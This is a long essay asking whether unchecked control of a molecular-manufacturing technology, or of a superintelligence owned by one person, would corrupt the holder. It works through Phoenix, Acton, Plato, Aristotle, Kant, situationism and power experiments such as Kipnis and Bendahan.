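# Would absolute power corrupt the owner of a technology that can make almost anything?

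## What power would the holder have, and what would count as corruption?

Nearly everyone who has studied whether power corrupts has looked at people whose power had limits, such as kings who needed soldiers and tax collectors, presidents who needed votes, and company heads who needed customers and staff. A thought experiment removes those limits. One person, the holder, controls an unlimited productive technology, which can make almost any physical thing, in almost any quantity, with little labour or cost. No law, rival or workforce can restrain the holder. Would that person become morally worse, stay the same, or perhaps become better?

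The answer may depend on who the person is, so suppose that the same machine goes to three different people.

The first holder is a businessman who got the machine by luck. He might have bought the assets of a failed laboratory and found the working machine in the basement. He wants money, comfort and the good opinion of people he knows, and he is decent about how he gets them. His career has trained him to get things by offering people something they want in return. We can't infer from how he got the machine whether he wants to rule others.

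The second is the scientist who built the technology. She wanted no gain from it and turned down the patent and the money. She built it out of curiosity and hoped it would be useful. She is used to colleagues checking her work, and she has often been right when they doubted her. She sought the technology, but she never sought power over anybody.

The third holder is a head of state who was corrupt long before the machine existed. He fought for power and won it, then sold contracts, jailed critics and kept his office through favours and fear. Later, he sent his security service to seize the machine.

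### The machine

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, worked out the first detailed version of such a technology in the 1980s. Molecular manufacturing would use machines that place molecules precisely to build products and can also copy themselves. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) traces the idea from Drexler's 1981 paper on protein design to the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) treats the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes protein, as proof that the principle works, since it follows instructions in an RNA molecule to link the ingredients in the right order.

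The proposed device is a nanofactory. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that might fit on a desktop and use natural gas or propane, electricity and cooling. Chris Phoenix, later research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, explained how it would work in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), an article for the Federation of American Scientists. Assemblers far too small to see would each make a tiny block containing a motor, a computer or another assembler. Simple robotics would join the blocks into larger pieces, completing a full-sized product a few hours after the design file was entered.

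A nanofactory can make another nanofactory, and most of the economic consequences come from that. A second factory costs no more than anything else the first one makes, so Phoenix expected manufacturing capacity to double within hours. If it doubled every ten hours, one factory would become about a million after twenty doublings, or a little over eight days, provided there was enough feedstock and power.

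Nobody has built a machine that can make almost anything, and Umbrello and Baum allow that nobody ever may. Ventura rejects the idea of a magic box that turns dirt and sunlight into whatever its owner likes. A real system would need prepared feedstock, energy, error control and a library of tested processes, and different materials might need different conditions. Phoenix wrote in 2003 that the technology might arrive in as little as ten years, which it did not. Laboratories have so far produced small demonstrations. Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, reports that Megan Cowie and colleagues used a scanning tunnelling microscope to deposit carbon two atoms at a time and link the pairs into chains, but that this is not yet a molecular assembler. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes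 an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves individual molecules to build materials.

A later version of the thought experiment starts from superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person at almost every intellectual task. In this version the holder first owns the AI, which then designs and runs the factories and does the work of the engineers and managers whom an owner would otherwise have to hire. Nobody has built that in the form imagined either. Writers have long discussed the two ideas together. Mark Gubrud, for example, argued in a 1997 paper archived by the Foresight Institute that self-replicating factories and arms production run entirely by AI would upset the balance between rival powers in the same way. Both versions raise the same moral question, because it depends only on a person being able to have whatever he or she asks for.

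The thought experiment assumes that one person keeps the technology, which may be its least realistic part. Toth-Fejel, in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, predicts that almost everyone would have a nanofactory within a few months or years of the first sale, since the first thing any owner would print is another one. *Why are fictional inventors anti trade*, a short essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that inventors in stories use their inventions to seize power, while real ones sell them. On this view, the businessman would use the technology to do business. But Phoenix thought its military and economic value so large that no state or company could risk letting a competitor control it, which gives whoever has it first a strong reason to keep it.

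### How the ordinary limits fall away

For most goods, scarcity would be the first limit to disappear. Umbrello and Baum sum up Drexler's vision as an effectively infinite supply at negligible production cost, so the holder could feed a continent without giving anything up. A few things would stay scarce because the machine could not make them, such as friends, first place in a contest, and the original of a famous painting.

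The holder would also no longer need workers. A very rich person today still depends on other people to turn money into houses, food and aircraft, and those people can strike or resign. Phoenix expected fully automated, self-copying factories to lower the value of both labour and capital, and he later doubted that people's voices would still matter to those in power once a nation's output needed almost no labour. Mike Treder made the same argument about countries in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He argued that a state that can make everything for itself has less reason to stay on good terms with its neighbours. The holder would likewise have less reason to stay on good terms with everyone else.

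Rivals are harder to remove, but doubling helps whoever starts first. If capacity doubles every ten hours, a competitor who begins a week late has roughly a hundred-thousandth of the holder's capacity, until one of them runs short of materials. Phoenix thought that the first controller could make more computers than the rest of the world combined, and could develop new weapons far faster and more cheaply than before. Gubrud worried about rough equals, each under pressure to strike first, but a holder with a long enough lead has no equals.

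Law goes last because it depends on the other three. A court order binds a billionaire because the police are stronger than his bodyguards, and because the officials who enforce it want their salaries and fear their superiors. Neither reason would apply to someone who could make a police force larger than the state's, with no officers who might refuse an order. Toth-Fejel thought that even an ordinary government would probably become a dictatorship if it had unrestricted use of nanotechnology to enforce its rules.

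The remaining power is absolute in the sense that no other person or institution can check it. It may not be secure, because the holder may still have reason to fear losing it. Phoenix expected the cost of developing a nanofactory to fall from billions of dollars to perhaps $100 million within a decade, at which point many laboratories would try. A holder who believed this could control everything and still have a motive to search the whole world for rival projects.

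### Phoenix's case for limits

Phoenix (2006), in *The Need For Limits*, drew two conclusions, one of them about planning. People who proposed ways to manage molecular manufacturing, including Phoenix's own centre, had usually assumed some larger order, such as the rule of law, within which somebody would carry out the plan. If the technology is strong enough for its users to make their own law, that order may not exist when it is needed. A licensing scheme, for example, works only on someone who fears losing the licence. Phoenix's point seems right, and for a sole holder it is true almost by definition.

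He also concludes that people without external limits degenerate, and he rejects three reasons to hope otherwise. He suspects that Enlightenment morality, which might restrain people from within, flourished while machines made each worker several times more productive, and so worth treating well, and that it will fade as automation makes workers dispensable. He doesn't expect people to be good if left alone, because some will cheat, others who hate being taken advantage of will join them, and the occasional saint will not stop the decline. He also doubts that competition between leaders would keep each of them in check, since he expects any such contest to be unstable and to end with one winner and massive oppression.

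Most of this argument is about groups. The spiral of cheating needs many players, each afraid of being the only honest one, and a sole holder has no other players to fear. Phoenix's other illustrations, a population that breeds until its resources run out and the excesses of political revolutions, also involve many actors, and revolutionaries usually have enemies who frighten them. He therefore explains fairly well how a world full of nanofactory owners could go wrong, but explains much less well why a single owner would. His remark about the Enlightenment does apply to a single owner. If people treat one another well partly because they need one another, a person who needs nobody has lost one reason for decency. Phoenix does not settle how many other reasons would remain, and none of the several remedies he considered satisfied him.

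At least one other person in this small field shared his worry early on. The Foresight Institute's *Tihamer Toth-Fejel on Abuse of Power* announced a position paper entitled "The Abuse of Power on the Eve of the Nanotechnology Revolution". Its position statement also invoked Lord Acton's line about power and called for precautions so that humanity would survive.

### What Acton was arguing about

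The line comes from a private letter that Acton, an English historian and a Catholic, wrote on 5 April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, a clergyman who was publishing a history of the papacy. According to First Things' *Power and corruption*, Acton had reviewed the history critically in a journal that Creighton edited, and Creighton printed the review but complained about it privately.

In the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Acton and Creighton disagreed about how historians should judge popes and kings. Creighton thought that anyone engaged in great affairs occupied a representative position, which called for special consideration. Acton thought that any presumption should be against the powerful and should grow with their power, because "Historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility." No court had tried the popes who set up the Inquisition, so he thought historians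 had to. He then wrote, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Popular versions drop "tends", which hedges only the first half. In the next sentence, which gets less attention, he wrote that "great men are almost always bad men", even when they have influence and no authority, and that authority makes this worse. So he was making one claim about what office does to people and another about what sort of people become great. As evidence, he said he had heard that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary and that William III ordered the extirpation of a clan. These charges against individuals don't compare anyone before and after taking power, or rulers with ordinary people in the same position. I'd call Acton's view a rule for judging the powerful rather than a finding about them. The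 Wilson Quarterly's *The Lord's Judgment*, on an essay by the historian Perez Zagorin, notes that few historians have been able to follow such an absolute code.

In his reply, Creighton agreed that men in power almost always have lower morals than the mass of men, but he thought there was generally a point below which they could not sink with impunity. The holder would have no such limit. Creighton also often suspected that people are tolerant only because they recognise that no party is strong enough to crush the others, and not because tolerance is a virtue in them. If he was right, an ordinary person might become intolerant on gaining the machine without any change of character.

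Acton came close to this view himself. In a list of maxims for historians, he wrote that goodness was generally supported by its environment and rarely showed the strength of an isolated will and conscience. The holder would have little else to rely on. But neither man was writing about the kind of power the holder would have, since even the most absolute pope in Creighton's volumes needed clerks to write his orders and soldiers to carry them out.

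### Four things that "power corrupts" can mean

Corruption here means that holding power makes the holder's conduct, values or judgement morally worse. Bribery is one small part of it. Even with that definition, people who say "power corrupts" may mean any of four things, which are easy to confuse.

One form of corruption would be a change in values, where the holder comes to want worse things. For example, an employer who once lay awake over every dismissal might enjoy firing people ten years later.

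In *exposure*, the holder wanted those things all along and can now safely act on them. A man who always despised his neighbours stops being polite once he no longer needs them. Robert Caro, the biographer of the American president Lyndon Johnson, holds this view. He told an interviewer, in History News Network's *Robert Caro*, that what power always does is "reveal", and that this happens when a leader "doesn't need anybody anymore". Conduct can then get worse or better without any change in character. Caro says in Truthdig's *Robert Caro, LBJ and the Pursuit of Power* that power can "cleanse". Johnson blackmailed a girl out of a school election on his way up and later steered civil rights legislation through the Senate. The case is suggestive, but senators and presidents do need people, especially voters, so Johnson never reached the condition Caro describes.

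*Worsened judgement* means that the holder's aims stay good but their decisions get worse. For example, a ruler might flood three villages with a well-meant dam because nobody dared to mention them. Econlib's *Can We Pick Better Leaders?* reports an argument of this type from Brian Klaas, a political scientist at University College London, that leaders become remote from the people they lead, lose empathy and make cruel decisions. Lost empathy could develop into changed values, and in practice an observer might not be able to tell whether a leader's judgement or values had changed.

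Selection means that bad people are more likely to gain power in the first place, as when a bully applies for a job as a prison guard. The power doesn't make them worse. Klaas emphasizes this in *Corruptible*, and The Psychologist adds that power attracts different people when they think of it as a responsibility rather than an opportunity. The result looks like corruption, because a bad person is in charge, but strictly it isn't, because the power didn't change the person.

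Klaas keeps the causes apart because, as he says in an interview with The Art of Manliness, someone who was already awful and was not changed by power calls for a different solution from a good person whom power turned bad. The four meanings also lead to different predictions for the three holders.

| | Businessman | Scientist | Head of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed values | Declines from a decent start | Declines too, and may come to want obedience | Becomes worse than he was |
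| Exposure | Depends on what customers and the law had been holding back | Depends on whether she cared about being obeyed, which her indifference to money does not settle | Does openly what he did in secret, or stops if he stole only to stay safe |
| Worsened judgement | Means well and makes very large mistakes | Loses the colleagues who caught her errors | Already hears mostly flattery, so the same errors reach further |
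| Selection | No decline, since luck picked him | Little or no decline, since she did not seek power | Bad from the start, and no worse for the machine |

The businessman is the clearest test of whether power corrupts, because he became the owner by luck. If he turns cruel, it is hard to explain that by saying that corrupt people are more likely to gain power. The head of state is a much weaker test, because if he was already corrupt and remains so, either explanation fits.

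Bad conduct is not a perfect sign of corruption either. Klaas thinks that people overestimate how much power corrupts, and Leading Blog's *Corruptible* (2022) lists his four reasons: powerful people face choices where every option is bad, they get better at wrongdoing with practice, they have more opportunities for it, and others watch them more closely. The first three would apply especially strongly to the holder, but the fourth would apply only if the holder let others watch. The businessman might do more harm in a week than in his whole previous life simply because he could do more of everything.

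Luck decides who gets the machine, but each holder must then continually choose to keep it. A businessman who would rather sell it, or a scientist who would rather publish the design, drops out of the thought experiment. After twenty years, the people still holding absolute power will be those who wanted to, whatever they were like at the start.

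## Would a good person stay good with nothing to fear?

Plato asked a similar question about 2,400 years ago, with a magic ring in place of the machine. In Book II of *The Republic*, his dialogue about justice, his brother Glaucon complains that nobody has given him a satisfactory reason to prefer justice to injustice. Glaucon defends injustice as hard as he can, though he doesn't believe it is better, so that Socrates, the main speaker, will have to answer him properly.

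Glaucon starts with what he calls the common view of where justice comes from. On this view, the best thing for a person is to do wrong and get away with it, and the worst is to suffer wrong without being able to hit back. Most people can't do the first or avoid the second, so they agree not to wrong each other, and they call the agreement law. Glaucon says that a real man who was strong enough to refuse this agreement "would be mad" to accept it, and the holder of the technology would be that strong.

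In the story, Gyges was a shepherd who served the king of Lydia. After a storm and an earthquake, he climbed down into a hole in the ground and found a hollow bronze horse. Inside it was a huge dead body wearing a gold ring, which he took. Later, sitting among the other shepherds, he happened to turn the ring's setting towards his palm, and they began to talk about him as if he had left. He tried it several more times, and each time it made him invisible. So he got himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the throne.

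Glaucon now imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone believes that injustice pays better than justice for a person who can get away with it.
2. People do what they believe will pay.
3. So people act justly only because they fear punishment and a bad name.
4. The ring takes away both fears.
5. So the just man and the unjust man would end up acting alike.

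The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which Glaucon simply asserts. His only example is the shepherd Gyges, and nothing in the story suggests that Gyges was honest beforehand. Adeimantus, another of Plato's brothers, repeats the argument but allows that a few people might hate injustice through some divine inspiration or might know the truth about it.

Glaucon also concludes that people are just only against their will, but this wouldn't follow even if everyone who wore the ring turned criminal. A man who keeps promises because he values them might still break one for a kingdom. That would show that his honesty had limits, but he might have been honest for thirty years without thinking about punishment. Glaucon assumes that the ring exposes a motive that was always there, but it might instead create a temptation the man had never faced.

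### Hiding and not needing to hide

The ring works by hiding its wearer, but the technology's holder could act openly and fear no one. Gyges needed the queen's help, and the king's guards could have killed him if they had caught him with the ring turned the wrong way.

But the ring-wearer can keep a good reputation, which the holder would lose because everyone would know what he had done. Glaucon's perfectly unjust man has the best reputation in the city, and he enjoys the marriages, business partners and honours that come with it. A holder who wants people to think well of him, like the businessman, would still have a reason to behave, at least until he noticed that frightened people praise him whatever he does. Glaucon likewise says that onlookers would privately think a ring-wearer who never stole was an idiot, but would praise him to one another because they feared suffering injustice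 themselves.

The machine also removes some temptations. Glaucon expects the ring-wearer to steal from the market, enter any house, sleep with anyone, and kill people or free them from prison as he likes. Someone who can make anything has little reason to steal goods. The other crimes involve power over people, and the machine would make them easier.

The technology would also let its owner do some good deeds with almost no sacrifice. Glaucon wanted to test the just man by taking away every reward, so he imagined him living his whole life with a reputation as a villain and finally being tortured and impaled for it. Feeding a continent with the technology would be a much easier test of its owner's goodness.

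### Plato's reply

Socrates takes most of the remaining dialogue to answer, and he redefines justice to do it. In Book IV of *The Republic* he divides the soul into reason, a spirited part that gets angry and wants honour, and appetite. A person is just when each part does its own work and reason is in charge, and unjust when the parts are in conflict. Socrates compares justice to health, and argues that just acts make the soul just while unjust acts make it unjust. So a thief with a ring damages himself with every theft, even if nobody sees him.

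In Book IX of *The Republic*, Socrates thinks that everyone, even a good person, has lawless desires that come out in dreams, and that in some people law and reason keep them down. The tyrant is a slave to these desires and does awake what other people do only in their sleep. The desires multiply as he indulges them. When his money runs out, he robs his parents, then houses, then temples. If he goes on to rule a city, power makes him "more jealous, more faithless, more unjust, more friendless" than he was at first. Socrates calculates that a good king's life is 729 times more pleasant than the tyrant's, though his arithmetic is very doubtful.

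Some of this wouldn't apply to the holder, because Socrates's tyrant is wretched partly from poverty and fear. Socrates explains the fear by imagining a man who owns fifty slaves. In a city he sleeps soundly, because all the other free citizens would defend him. If a god carried him off to a wilderness with his family and his slaves, he would be terrified, and would soon be flattering the slaves and promising them freedom. The tyrant always lives with that fear, but a holder with secure power wouldn't, because machines could guard his house. He would never run out of money either. The claim that desires grow when a person feeds them would still apply. The holder could satisfy most of his desires forever, but not the desire to be loved, because the machine could not make anyone love him.

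If Socrates is right that injustice ruins the person who commits it, the holder has an excellent reason to be just. But people often ignore excellent reasons, as smokers do. Plato can reply that reason rules a just person and would never choose ruin, but this makes it true by definition that a just person would resist the ring. If a man who had been honest for fifty years used the ring to murder a king, Plato could say that he had never really been just. This definition doesn't help predict what the businessman will do, because fifty honest years under the law look the same whether reason or fear of the police kept him honest.

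The new definition has another difficulty. McAleer observes in *Starting to Answer the First Question* that it makes justice a matter of a person's inner state instead of their behaviour, while Glaucon was asking about theft and murder. The philosopher David Sachs argued in *A Fallacy in Plato's Republic* (1963) that Plato never shows that a person with a well-ordered soul would avoid ordinary crimes. Plato could answer that such crimes come from uncontrolled greed or ambition. That seems right about most theft and murder, but it works less well for a calm, self-controlled owner of the technology who clears a million people out of a valley because he is sure it's for the best.

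In Book X of *The Republic*, Socrates concludes that people should do what is just whether or not they have the ring, but the story he tells next suggests that he doesn't expect many to do so. A soldier named Er comes back from the dead and reports seeing souls choose their next lives. The soul with first choice grabbed the greatest tyranny on offer, and only afterwards noticed that it would involve eating his own children. In his previous life he had lived in a well-ordered state and behaved well, but only out of habit, without philosophy. Odysseus, whose troubles had cured him of ambition, chose last. He searched for a long time until he found the quiet life of a private man, and said he would have picked it even if he had gone first.

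Plato's *Laws*, a later dialogue, is even more pessimistic. Its main speaker compares a soul with too much power to a small ship with too much sail. He says no young mortal who answers to nobody can hold the highest position on earth without falling into folly. His examples are Persian kings. Cyrus was usually away at war, and the people who raised his sons let nobody oppose the boys and made everyone praise whatever they did. One son, Cambyses, killed his brother and then lost the throne through drink and debauchery. Darius, who was not a king's son and had no luxurious upbringing, ruled well. But he raised his son Xerxes in the palace, and Xerxes repeated most of Cambyses's mistakes.

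The speaker admits part of this is guesswork, and a handful of kings can't show whether upbringing or power did the harm. If upbringing did, the three holders might be safer than Cambyses, since all of them grew up being told no. But later in the dialogue the speaker drops the condition about youth. He says even a person who knows the public good should come first will not keep putting it first once he has absolute power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* lists this principle, in the words most people know from Acton, among the ideas in the *Laws* that have lasted.

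Plato thought that a few people who were free to act unjustly had still lived justly, including the Athenian statesman Aristeides. But Aristeides was never as free as the technology's owner would be, because the Athenians could vote to banish him, and once did.

### What happens to a habit without its occasions

Aristotle, Plato's student, had more faith in habit. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that no one can train a stone to rise by throwing it upwards ten thousand times, but people can acquire virtues by practising, as they learn the lyre. One just act doesn't make a person just. He has to know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from "a firm and unchangeable character".

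Aristotle says later in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a state of character doesn't produce its opposite. A doctor can use his skill to cure or to poison, but a just character leads only to just acts, just as health doesn't make anyone walk like a sick man. A person who is just in this sense would not start stealing if the police went away, because fear of the police wasn't what kept him from stealing.

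Aristotle also suggests how to recognise such a person in advance. Someone who gives up a pleasure is temperate if they do it gladly, but not if they resent it. By this test, a businessman who has always paid fair wages but always complained about it is less likely to stay good with absolute power than you would expect from his record.

But practice can also undo a virtue. Aristotle writes that people become just or unjust through their dealings with others, and brave or cowardly through what they do in danger. The holder, who needs nothing that other people sell, would have few ordinary dealings with them and face almost no danger. Aristotle thought it absurd to imagine the gods making contracts, returning deposits or bravely facing risks, because they have no occasion to. The holder would be in nearly the same position, and Glaucon likewise thought the ring would let its wearer live "like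 a God among men".

Aristotle says that acting differently destroys a virtue, and he compares virtue to bodily strength, which too little exercise destroys. The comparison suggests that a virtue also fades when nobody uses it, though he doesn't quite say so. If the comparison holds, a businessman who has kept his word to suppliers for thirty years won't become a liar on the day he stops needing them, but he may be badly out of practice ten years later. He could still practise keeping his word by playing cards with old friends for small stakes and paying what he owed, although the money would mean nothing to him.

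The holder would still have occasion to practice some virtues. He could practice temperance more than ever, since he could have any pleasure at any hour, and Aristotle thinks that people who never refuse a pleasure become self-indulgent. Generosity is a less clear case, because Aristotle places it between giving too much and giving too little, and the holder could hardly give more than he could spare. Aristotle also treats large-scale spending as a separate virtue, magnificence. A man who has tipped well and lent money to friends all his life has had no practice at supplying a continent, and he could do it very badly while feeling as generous as ever.

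### Harman, Doris and the seminary students

All this assumes that people have the sort of character Aristotle described. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman doubted this in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), where he argued that character as people ordinarily think of it may not exist. John Doris took the milder view in *Lack of Character* (2002) that people have lasting but narrow traits. A man might be reliably brave when sailing in rough weather with friends, for example, but not in other settings. Both philosophers, known as situationists, held that circumstances explain much of the conduct that observers attribute to character.

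Both relied on an experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson, *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). Forty students at a seminary in Princeton each had to walk to another building to give a short talk. Some were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger, and the others about jobs for seminary graduates. The experimenters told some students that they were late, others that the assistant was ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

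Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those who were due straight away and 10% of those who were late. The students' answers to questions about their religious beliefs did not predict who would help.

The study was small. Those percentages come to 5 students out of 8, 10 out of 22, and 1 out of 10, so the widely quoted contrast between the first and last groups depends on eighteen people. Darley and Batson also reported that the topic of the talk made no significant difference, though 53% of the students preparing to talk about the parable helped, compared with 29% of the others. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald reanalysed the data in 1975 and concluded that they gave no good reason to rule out an effect. When Batson and colleagues ran a related experiment in 1978, hurry mainly reduced helping among students who thought the experimenter badly needed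 them. So hurry does seem to matter, but the late students may have been torn between two people who were relying on them.

Another of Doris's examples has weaker support. Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported in 1972 that 14 of 16 people who found a dime in a phone booth then helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who found nothing. Two other teams tried and failed to reproduce this result in the 1970s.

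Defenders of virtue ethics have replied that these experiments test the wrong thing. In *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), Rachana Kamtekar argued that situationists treat a trait as a tendency to behave in one standard way, whereas a virtue in the ancient sense involves a person's whole way of reasoning about what to do. A student who hurries past because he has promised to be somewhere may be weighing his duties badly, but that doesn't show he lacks character. Other defenders add that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Aristotle complained that most people talk about goodness without practising it, like patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then do nothing he orders. Doris answered that if hardly anyone can become virtuous, virtue ethics is of little use as a guide for everyone else.

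That reply saves Aristotle's theory, but it gives little reason to think the businessman would stay good with nothing to fear. If full virtue is rare, he probably doesn't have it, and his decency probably depends a good deal on customers, neighbours and courts. Doris's narrow traits fit him fairly well, since he is honest with people who can take their business elsewhere, but nobody has seen how he treats people who have no alternative.

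The seminary experiment is weak evidence about absolute power. It covers a few minutes of one afternoon, and the students were under pressure to be somewhere on time for someone else, which would never happen to the holder. Situationism also doesn't clearly predict that the holder would get worse. If surroundings shape conduct, surroundings that encourage kindness might make the holder kind. But the holder, unlike the students, would choose the surroundings, including who is in the room and whether they may disagree. Doris advised people to avoid situations in which they would have to rely on their own good character, and by that standard the safest course would be to turn the machine down.

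### Kant on philosophers and kings

In *The Republic* Plato wanted philosophers to rule because they would know what justice was. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, thought this was a bad idea. He explained why in the *Second Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace*, an essay in the form of a treaty. The supplement contains a "secret article" under which states that are armed for war must consult philosophers about the conditions for peace. Kant keeps it secret because governments would find it humiliating to ask their own subjects for advice. To consult philosophers, governments only have to let them speak freely in public, which they will do unless someone stops them.

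Kant thought philosophers shouldn't become kings, because "the possession of power inevitably corrupts the untrammeled judgment of reason." He worried more about how rulers think than about what they want. He comes closest to explaining how power corrupts judgment in a remark about lawyers, who in his account speak for the power of the state. Their symbols are the scales of justice and the sword, which they should use to protect the scales from outside influence. But when the scales don't tip the way they would like, they put the sword on them too. A person who can settle a question by force has less reason to think it through. A philosopher without power has to persuade people, and some of them will find her mistakes.

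Kant doesn't argue for his strong claim that the corruption is inevitable. His example of lawyers shows a temptation, which some lawyers presumably resist. He also trusts philosophers partly because he thinks that, as a class, they are incapable of plotting and lobbying, which some people who have worked in universities would dispute.

Kant's remedy needs a ruler who listens to philosophers. Zhao (2025), in *Kant on the Political Obligation of Philosophers*, reads the secret article as the start of a gradual move towards a republic. Rulers first let philosophers speak and quietly learn from them, then give all citizens the same freedom, and finally give up the power to make laws. A holder would need neither taxes nor soldiers from those citizens, and so could let philosophers publish freely but ignore what they wrote.

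### How soon a good holder would change

These views differ on how soon, if ever, a businessman or scientist who really was good beforehand would go wrong. Glaucon would expect it within days, as soon as the owner believed that nobody could hit back. Plato would expect much the same from someone who was decent only through law or habit, and would expect that person to grow worse every year. He thought someone ruled by reason would hold out, though by the time he wrote the *Laws* he seems to have had little hope of finding such a person.

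On Aristotle's view, a holder with a firm character would behave much as before in the first year. Any decline in that character would be slow and would probably begin with fair dealing, because the holder would no longer need to practise it. Harman and Doris would put little trust in the holder's earlier record and ask who was around the holder and what those people were free to say. Kant would expect the holder's judgement to decline before their intentions did.

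A month of good behaviour would therefore be strong evidence against Glaucon's view but almost none against the slow decline that Aristotle's comparison with strength suggests. Kant's prediction would be the hardest for the owner to check, because an owner whose judgement had failed would need that same judgement to notice.

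## Does power change people, or do worse people win it?

Plato and Kant had to argue from kings and imagined shepherds. Since the 1970s psychologists have tested ordinary people, usually by putting some of them in charge of others for an hour or so and recording what they do. An hour is very short compared with a reign, but an experimenter can choose the bosses by lot, so that bosses and workers start out as the same sort of people. Any later difference between them must then come from the position or from chance. With kings and presidents, nobody can tell how much they already differed from other people before they took office.

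### Approach and inhibition

Most of this research draws on the approach-inhibition theory of power, which the American psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003. Powerful people have plenty of rewards, such as money, praise and good food, and others seldom punish them or get in their way. People without power face more threats, and much of what happens to them depends on somebody else's mood. *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017) describes two systems of motivation that the theory takes from earlier psychology. One moves a person towards good things, and the other makes a person stop and look out for danger. According to Keltner and colleagues, having power activates the first system and lacking it activates the second. So powerful people should notice rewards more, feel better, decide faster and less carefully, and act with less restraint.

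Some of these acts are very small. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* (2017) describes an experiment in which Adam Galinsky and colleagues had 66 people write about a time when either they had power over someone or someone had power over them. Each person then did a task while a fan blew annoyingly in their face. About two thirds of those who had written about having power pushed the fan away, compared with fewer than a third of the others.

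Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University and his colleagues tested the whole theory in *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis in Psychological Bulletin. They pooled 1,712 effect sizes, which measure how strongly power is linked to some outcome, from 813 samples with 269,534 participants. The results largely supported the theory. Power was linked to attention to rewards, good mood, quick thinking and uninhibited behaviour, and less strongly to reduced fear or caution. It seemed to affect behaviour mostly through people's feelings, and less through their thoughts.

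Weaker restraint isn't in itself corruption, because restraint holds back good acts as well as bad ones. A shy clerk who says nothing when his manager bullies a colleague may speak up once he is a manager himself. In *Why power makes people bolder*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, Sabey says that people with power are more likely to help others and speak their minds, and also more likely to be aggressive, take risky decisions and commit sexual harassment. If he is right, the theory predicts that the owner will act more, but not whether those acts will be good or bad.

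Guinote's account does a little better on this point. She thinks power makes people pursue whatever goal is uppermost in their minds, which usually isn't pleasure. The goal may come from their job, their character or the task in front of them. When researchers asked business managers in 15 countries about their goals, growth of the business came first. In another experiment, hungry people with power ate more than hungry people without it, and Guinote thinks power makes people seek such pleasures mainly when they are short of them. The holder would never be short of food and would have no job to supply goals, so on her account the holder's character and passing circumstances would matter even more than a manager's do.

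The size of the meta-analysis doesn't settle whether power makes people bold or bold people are more likely to gain power. Some of the research compares managers with their subordinates, and bold people may get promoted more often. Guinote reports that dominance, the habit of asserting oneself to gain influence, predicts who rises to power better than any other trait does. We would therefore expect a link between rank and boldness even if power didn't make people bolder.

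A second meta-analysis complicates the theory. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *权力接近−抑制行为理论* ("the approach-inhibition theory of power and behaviour"), pooled 245 samples and separated the power people actually have from the power they feel they have. Felt power predicted behaviour better. Actual power made people bolder only by making them feel powerful, and apart from that it made them more inhibited. This result suggests that getting the machine might not change the holder much until they feel powerful, which could take quite some time if the scientist keeps thinking of it as laboratory equipment.

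### Kipnis's managers

Much of this work started with the experiment in David Kipnis's *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972). MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, gives its main figures. Kipnis had 28 business students each manage a small group of workers in a simulated company. Half of the managers had powers such as giving raises, cutting pay and transferring workers. The other half could only talk to them. The managers never met the workers, who didn't exist, and Kipnis had fixed the workers' output in advance.

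The managers with powers used them. They tried to influence their workers 198 times, and relied on persuasion alone in only 32 attempts, or 16%. That doesn't reflect very badly on them, since managers who can offer raises are expected to do so. But they also thought less of the workers, rating them lower than the other managers did, and were much less likely to attribute the workers' effort to the workers' own motivation. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a coke, 35% of the managers with powers were interested, compared with 79% of those without.

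Kipnis's explanation was that a boss who gets results with pay and threats concludes that the pay and threats produced them. The worker then seems like someone who does nothing unless pushed, and like poor company. This change in judgement could later turn into contempt. The explanation would also apply to the technology's owner, even if he had no workers. A businessman who supplies a whole city with food and houses will be thanked often, and he may decide that people are civil to him only because he supplies them.

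The evidence for Kipnis's explanation is thin, though. Each group had only 14 managers, so the percentages for coffee represent 5 and 11 people. The managers who tried hardest to influence their workers also rated them lowest, which fits the explanation, but they may well have intervened more because they already thought the workers were lazy.

MacLellan's attempt to repeat Kipnis's experiment, in an undergraduate thesis, is weak evidence either way. Seven students emailed invented workers about a Sudoku puzzle. MacLellan reported that the students hardly ever used their powers, but he counted only threats. In Kipnis's experiment, offering a raise was also one of the powers, and all four of MacLellan's students who could offer a two-dollar raise did so. Three of the seven openly doubted that the workers existed.

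### Leaders who could pay themselves

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) provides much better evidence. The researchers used real followers and real money, and avoided telling anyone the experiment was about power. In their first study, they randomly assigned 162 business students at a Swiss university to lead either one or three other students in the same room. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how much everyone would earn. The leader could leave the payments alone, give up a little so the followers got more, or take more at the followers' expense. Taking more always reduced the total payout, because the followers lost six units for every five the leader gained. Some leaders also had a fourth option, to take much larger sums in the same way.

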